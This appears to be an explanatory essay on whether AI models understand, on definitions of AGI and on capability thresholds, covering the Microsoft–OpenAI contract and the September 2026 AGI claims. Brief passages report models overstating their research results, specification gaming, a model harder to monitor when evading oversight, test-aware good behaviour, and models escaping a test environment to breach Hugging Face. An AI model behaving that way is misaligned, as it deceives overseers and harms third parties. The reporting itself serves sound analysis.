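Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes another test that includes later models. An agent receives a sample of unknown material and a program that simulates how heat passes through it. The agent can design four experiments and must report properties such as the sample's conductivity, with the uncertainty of each figure. The simulator may leave out something real, such as a glued joint or heat escaping through the sides, in which case an agent that merely adjusts the simulator to fit the data will report the wrong conductivity.

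This resembles the fire investigator's problem of knowing when it is safe to ignore the resistance of the wires. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models handled this only at their highest reasoning settings. At least in this setting, then, the leading models can now detect that a theory they have been given is wrong.

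### The same verdict for different reasons

The experiment on news sources that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cited against the Nature commentary comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, classified 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable after receiving the text of each home page. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate sites by published standards, such as whether a site corrects errors and discloses its owners.

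The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35% of those. They were also more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned right.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the models as often matching human evaluators, which is true of the experts but not of the public. In a second experiment, members of the public and agents based on Gemini both chose criteria and looked at pages before giving a verdict. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the public's ratings had little or no relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected 80% of the sites that the public considered reliable.

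The agents and the public also ranked the criteria differently. Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* reports that people relied on rhetoric, style and emotion, while the models relied on structure and on words associated with a site's reputation or ideology. This difference hardly shows that the people understood news better, because reputation is probably a better guide to reliability than emotional tone.

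The most damaging result for the models is how little evidence they needed. When Gemini received only a site's web address, its score on a standard measure of accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. They were apparently recalling what people say about each site more than assessing the page. People do this too, and Scientific American includes expectations about a source among the things a careful reader brings to a headline, but a good editor can also judge an unfamiliar site. Researchers could test whether the models assess content by putting well-sourced articles under a notorious site's address, or invented ones under a respected site's address, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

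*Label Over Logic?* (2026), a related study, asked people and three somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2, to judge the logic of comments on news headlines. Some comments were labelled as written by a person or by an AI, which has no bearing on whether an argument is sound. The labels biased people's judgements more than the models'.

### Mathematics that nobody had written down

A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found. The Jacobian conjecture is one of the easiest to explain of the open questions that AI systems settled in 2026.

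The conjecture, which the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about when someone can undo a calculation. For example, the rule that turns a pair of numbers (x, y) into (x + y², y) turns (1, 3) into (10, 3). Subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes this, since 10 − 3² = 1. Both the rule and the way of undoing it use only adding, subtracting and multiplying, so mathematicians call them polynomial maps.

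A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For this map, one arranges the rates of change in a square,

| | as x changes | as y changes |
|---|---|---|
| x + y² | 1 | 2y |
| y | 0 | 1 |

and computes 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1. The answer is 1 everywhere, so the map bends the plane without stretching or shrinking any area. Keller's conjecture was that whenever this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

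By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false for three or more variables. Any counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so the starting point can't be recovered from the result. A student can check one by calculating the determinant and putting both points into the formulas. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

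There are far too many possible polynomials to search by brute force. Three polynomials of degree 5 in three variables have 168 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3^168, or about 10^80, combinations to try. Something must have guided the search towards the few promising cases. Most likely, the model had some grasp of how the coefficients affect the determinant.

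One can find a counterexample without being able to explain it. Tao's "digestion" of the result suggests that mathematicians had to do at least some of the explaining themselves.

A new algorithm is better evidence on this point because it comes with a proof that it works in every case. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which one must choose "true" or "false" for each of n statements so as to satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, which is over a million for 20 statements and over a trillion for 40. The hypothesis was that every method must have this kind of growth, and many other results in computer science relied on it. In October, OpenAI released a refutation produced by an AI, with a proof that a computer had checked.

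*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They could hardly have done this if the original had contained no recognisable idea. Anthropic also posted a refutation, and said that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input on 16 October. That was ten days before OpenAI released its refutation, so the model can't have copied it from there.

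In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects a network, a problem that had been open for decades. In a statement quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, they said the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying.

Nine outside mathematicians had also verified May's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Together these results are much stronger evidence of understanding than any exam score, because they contain new methods that work in cases nobody had examined and that other people can extend. However, the evidence is limited to mathematics and neighbouring subjects, and successes get far more publicity than failed attempts.

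### Inventing a training method

Models have done less well at inventing new methods in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

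Failing to match a recent discovery is weak evidence against understanding, because most competent researchers would also fail. Two other findings are more worrying. The models overstated their results in their reports, which suggests that they misjudged them or didn't describe them honestly. Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew of the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, which is a little like defining a concept but struggling to use it.

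Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work and asked the scientists who had done that work to review the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists rejected both papers. The same kinds of failure appeared with a second model and harness. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the Princeton team recorded its predictions before the agents started, so it couldn't adjust them afterwards.

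Models do much better when the goal is precise. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to find the fastest way to train a small network, on a single chip, to recognise 94% of a standard set of pictures. Claude Fable 5, which had managed only 2% in Epoch AI's test, set the best result. The post's title also mentions specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while missing its purpose.

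The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* likewise reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model after a fairly vague request. The article also cites Anthropic's view that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. That fits Epoch AI's result, since inventing a new method is closer to a major change of approach than to incremental work.

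Models can settle famous conjectures but cannot invent a training method, and one likely reason is that mathematical ideas are easier to test. A mathematician, or a model, can check each step of a proof and discard a bad idea within minutes. A training experiment takes hours, costs money and often gives an ambiguous result, so a researcher needs good judgement about which ideas to try. Developers can also train models on millions of mathematical problems with checkable answers, but they have far fewer examples of good research decisions.

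### What does jagged performance show?

People often call this mixture of brilliance and failure "jagged intelligence". In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026), Melanie Mitchell gives the example of Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this to problems and found that every model they tested did substantially worse.

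Mitchell argues that a person's skill at one task usually predicts their skill at similar tasks, whereas a language model can solve very hard mathematical problems and then fail at one meant for children. She concludes that if language models have internal models of the world, these "are not like ours".

Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* quotes her earlier view that the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation". She and Martha Lewis tested this with letter puzzles. If "abcd" becomes "abce", then "qrst" should become "qrsu". But if the puzzle uses an alphabet in which b and u have swapped places, the letter after t is b, and the answer is "qrsb". People handled such changes well, while the GPT models of early 2024 did much worse.

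Her standard is good, but the evidence that models fail it is getting old. She says the strange failures have not gone away, yet the studies she describes in detail mostly used earlier systems. Astra's near-perfect score on games with unfamiliar rules suggests that the weakness she found with alphabets has largely disappeared. But there are newer failures. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly.

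Some sceptics set too high a standard when they take uneven performance as a sign that models don't understand anything. A model that invents a bad training method may still understand algebra, just as a mathematician who can't cook does.

The kiwi problem is harder to excuse, since the failure is within arithmetic. But people's abilities can be uneven within arithmetic too. In a 1985 study, Terezinha Carraher and colleagues posed as customers of children who sold food on the streets of Recife, Brazil. The children worked out 98% of the prices correctly, but only 37% of similar sums that the researchers later gave them as school exercises. They clearly understood some arithmetic, but couldn't yet carry it over from one setting to another.

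Models may still have a different kind of understanding. The Recife children's failures make sense once we know they had learned arithmetic by selling and had little schooling. A model's failures are often harder to predict, which is the strongest part of Mitchell's case. But models seem to differ from people mostly in which tasks they do well. When the leading models succeed at mathematics, they find ideas that people can follow, check and simplify, so we have little reason to think that what they grasp there is alien to us.

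The evidence best fits the view that models' understanding varies by subject, as people's does, but has gaps where people wouldn't expect them. An examiner can find these gaps by staying within the subject and changing details that shouldn't matter, as Apple's researchers did with the kiwis. So even if a model has settled mathematical conjectures, a hospital that wants to know whether it understands drug doses should test it on unusual patients and irrelevant details.

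## What is the AGI threshold used for, and has it been crossed?

People can set a sensible threshold for AGI only if they know what is supposed to happen when a machine reaches it. In the same way, a hospital that tests a model on drug doses can decide how good a score has to be because it knows what it will do with the result. Companies have used the term AGI to end rights under a contract, governments have put it in reports and research plans, and AI developers have planned for the dangers of AGI. In practice, all of them have come to rely mostly on things that are easier to check than general intelligence.

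### The clause in the Microsoft contract

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing power. OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft but kept AGI out of the deal, because its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had built AGI. Willison (2026) follows the arrangement from 2019 to its end in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

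The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too loose for a contract worth billions. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement instead defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence, but this definition suited the contract fairly well. OpenAI had capped those investors' returns, so Microsoft would have lost its rights at about the time the technology could generate enough profit to pay them in full.

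The clause also gave the two companies opposite financial interests in whether AGI had been reached, and OpenAI's own board would decide. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it until AGI arrived, each year's delay in recognising AGI would transfer $10 billion from OpenAI to Microsoft.

New terms in October 2025 gave the decision to outsiders. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less would now depend on the verdict:

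- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and would cover models that came after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology would last until AGI.

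The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or what definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition had not changed.

Two months later, the companies replaced the AGI clause with dates. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published, its licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. The companies had probably decided that a date would be easier to agree on than whether a machine was generally intelligent.

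### What laws and official reports require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't use the term AGI. It regulates "general-purpose" models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and their competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". Providers of models that pose a systemic risk have extra duties, such as safety testing and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

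A common estimate is that training takes six operations per adjustable number in the model for each piece of text it reads. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers that trains on 15 trillion pieces of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the line. With 20 trillion pieces it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the line, though the two models might be almost equally capable. The advantage of this measure is that developers can calculate it before training starts, whereas a panel of experts could judge whether a system was AGI only after it was built. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the same kind of line at 10²⁶.

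Official texts that mention AGI mostly recommend pursuing or studying it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It described AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine could meet the first half of this description and fall far short of the second. The International AI Safety Report, which experts prepared for about 30 governments in January 2025, describes AGI as a potential future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. The US defence authorisation law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to study, among other things, technologies that could lead to AGI.

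None of these texts makes understanding part of its definition. An older American law, the defence authorisation law for 2019, comes a little closer. It lists several kinds of AI, including a system "designed to think or act like a human", but a system designed only to act like a human would also qualify.

### Which dangers depend on what a system can do?

AI developers' safety plans set their own capability thresholds. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's preparedness framework. A model at this level could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities.

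This danger depends on what the system can do. If a criminal uses a program to break into a bank's computers, it makes no difference to the bank whether the program can also write essays or knows what a bank is. A program that could only hack, but did it equally well, would call for the same precautions. The danger of a system helping someone make a biological weapon also depends on what it can do. The risk to jobs depends mainly on what systems can do and what they cost.

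Other dangers depend on how a system represents its situation. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called this a serious decline. The model still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. To evade oversight deliberately, a model has to represent in some form that someone is watching and what they can see. If a model recognises a safety test, it might behave well only until the test is over, and then the testers would learn very little from a good result.

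An accurate picture of the situation can also make a system safer. Suppose two agents with equal hacking skill come across a server during a security exercise. One recognises that the server belongs to a hospital that isn't taking part, and stops. The other treats every machine it can reach as part of the exercise. A test of hacking skill would rate them the same. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models' skill made the breach possible, but it doesn't explain why they treated another company's systems as a fair target.

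Developers therefore need evidence about what a model takes its situation to be, as well as about its skills. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company would have to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by reading the model's internal activity along with its written reasoning. Herd wanted a single name for machines with both the skill and the awareness because he expected them to be the dangerous ones. But safety planners still have to measure the two separately, and they would learn little about either from knowing that a system counts as AGI.

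### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", and left readers to decide for themselves. The article also cites OpenAI's description of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. That description doesn't include a test for whether a system qualifies.

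Brockman was less definite elsewhere. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing". He had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, but now thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that in the spring he said he was "70 to 80% there". He gave no scale on either occasion, so nobody can check whether OpenAI covered the remaining 20 to 30% over the summer.

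A reporter also asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted by Siegler. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have depended on the result. Removing that clause made it much easier to talk about an "AGI era".

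Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. He gave no definition, though he had used one in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reports that definition as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. R&D World adds that Huang had in mind an app that goes viral and soon dies away, and that he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that shortly before his September post, he told investors on a call that the AGI milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, a limit that is hard to reconcile with calling it general.

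Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to give his word little weight without a test that others could apply. On the same day, Pachocki published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His argument doesn't depend on whether Astra is AGI.

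In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), two Australian researchers questioned Brockman's claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would disprove the claim if AGI means matching every human cognitive ability, but not if it means matching most of them. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans a system has to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to support the judgement. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to withhold the label, but it also prevents anyone from showing that Astra falls short.

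### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society responded on 10 September by comparing Astra's published results with the tests that researchers had proposed. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society concluded that these results provided evidence about several proposed components of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly tested Astra on others.

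Older tests are difficult to apply. The comparison had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by producing something its designers can't explain from its design. This was demanding when programmers wrote every rule, but it is much easier for a neural network, because its designers can't fully explain even its ordinary answers. Wozniak's coffee test needs a robot, so a language model can't take it alone.

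The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The result shows what the two models can do together, but only the conversion into checkable form is evidence about Astra. A laboratory could have one model that discovers proofs and another that runs an office without either being general.

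One of the more concrete tests began as a bet. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Gary Marcus is a longstanding critic of language models, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which is a fair bet only if the chance of eight successes by the end of 2027 is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. They sorted the tasks by the kind of person who could do them:

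- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning a new video game within hours.
- Two need an expert: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and the translation of proofs from across mathematics into a form that a computer can check.

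A system that completed all six tasks in the first two groups would still need to complete two from the last group. Hardly any human could pass, so success would be strong evidence of generality, as Marcus and Brundage say, but failure isn't evidence that a system is below the human level. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* similarly complains that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. Astra barely qualifies as AGI under Forrester's own 2025 criteria.

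Marcus thought that Astra might meet one or two of the ten tasks, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. That estimate now looks too low for AI as a whole. Astra has learned unfamiliar games faster than most people and has formalised a major proof, and AI systems have settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The bet allows different systems to do different tasks to some extent, but not a separate system for each of the ten, and its judges have broad discretion over what counts.

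### Already here, or still missing something?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks we crossed the threshold years ago. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already AGI, citing the models' ability to do things their developers had not directly trained them to do. On this view, AGI requires an open-ended range of abilities but no particular level of skill, much as a weak chess player is still playing chess.

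Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, disagrees. He has used Astra and finds that it is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first is a strange objection to a claim of human-level intelligence, since a machine at exactly that level would do only what people can do. The objection about creativity is more serious, and the year's mathematical results are only a partial answer to it, since people still chose most of the problems.

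The verdict on Astra in September 2026 depended largely on the definition:

| What AGI requires | Had Astra reached it? |
|---|---|
| Open-ended range through language (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, and so had much weaker models |
| Being generally smarter than humans (OpenAI) | Brockman thought so, but there was no agreed test |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Nobody had shown this |
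| Creating a $1 billion company (Huang in March) | Nobody had shown this |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Shown only for a set of small games |
| Eight of ten varied tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | No, in Marcus's view |
| Human-level ability with creativity (Goertzel) | No, in Goertzel's view |

The people in this table disagree about some facts, such as how creative Astra is. But Agüera y Arcas could accept everything Marcus says about the ten tasks and still hold that AGI arrived years ago. The same was true in February, when the Nature commentary declared that language models already had general intelligence.

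### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of capability will bring sudden effects on the world. Everyone who saw the first nuclear test in 1945 could tell that it had worked, they point out, whereas people have repeatedly announced AGI without anything obvious changing. New technology affects the economy only as firms reorganise their work around it, which can take decades. So if AGI means a capability, reaching it will change little at first, and if it means a large effect on the economy, people will recognise it only afterwards. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to control.

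Financial markets give their economic argument some support. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, are a better signal of AGI than share prices. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them a higher interest rate. A standard formula for this is

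r = ρ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth rate, and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, each additional percentage point of growth adds one point to the interest rate, which is also Halperin's rule of thumb. Investors who expected growth to rise from 2% to 10% would then push real rates up by about eight points.

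Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of this to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. He also cites a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. Investors evidently didn't expect Astra to transform the economy soon. They could be wrong, and a machine could be generally intelligent without raising growth much, so these figures are better evidence about the expected effects of AI than about whether AGI exists.

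Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weaker for some dangers. Firms may take years to reorganise their work around a new model, but a criminal can use a hacking tool the same day. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities from the start for this reason. A particular capability can therefore matter as soon as it appears, even if general intelligence does not.

### Replacing the goal

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argues for replacing the idea of AGI. It says that a good definition must describe something feasible, be consistent with its own words and allow people to measure progress, and that existing definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these conditions.

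Goldfeder and colleagues argue that definitions that refer to human abilities fail the second condition because human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is widely regarded as the best chess player in history but plays badly compared with a computer. They say we call him good only because other people are so much worse. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that brains don't have enough of these, so in practice people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

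Both sides can be right, because "general" rarely means unlimited. A general hospital doesn't treat every possible illness. The same point weakens the appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem averages over all possible problems, including endless ones with no pattern to learn, so it doesn't rule out one system being good at most of the tasks people care about.

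Their alternative is an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we can do, and can also fill gaps in human ability. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which is easier than measuring its performance on an endless list of them. But their goal still sets a threshold, higher than the one in most definitions of AGI, and people would have to agree on which tasks are important. They leave subjective understanding out of their framework because they know of no test for it that could guide engineers.

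Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has compared AGI with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. It has no exact edge, but a driver can still head for it and tell that it is getting closer. Someone in the middle of Oakland has certainly arrived, even if nobody can say at which junction they entered the Bay Area. This is a good reply to people who think AGI is meaningless because its boundary is vague.

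The comparison works only if people roughly agree on what AGI is, as the passengers do on where the Bay Area is. In the dispute over Astra, they don't. Agüera y Arcas thinks we passed the AGI threshold years ago, while Marcus thinks it is still a long way off. They disagree mostly because they mean different things by AGI, and defining either meaning more exactly wouldn't settle that.

### When a decision needs a line

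Some decisions need an exact threshold even where no natural one exists. In England, a driver commits an offence with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. Driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 81, but police and drivers need to know the limit in advance. The limit is useful because the amount of alcohol in the blood is closely related to the risk of a crash.

OpenAI's cyber threshold is one such line. Someone has to decide on a given day whether to release a model, and skill at breaking into protected systems is closely related to the harm OpenAI wants to prevent. The EU's threshold, based on the number of operations used to train a model, is less closely related to harm but easier to apply. Both thresholds can work without anyone deciding whether the model is generally intelligent.

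A threshold based on general ability would be useful when a decision depends on how wide a range of tasks machines can do. For example, a government might promise to support people's incomes once machines can do most paid work. It would have to say which jobs count, how well and at what cost a machine must do them, and who measures this. If machines then met the threshold in every office job but no building trade, the government would know whom to help first, whether or not anyone called the machines AGI.
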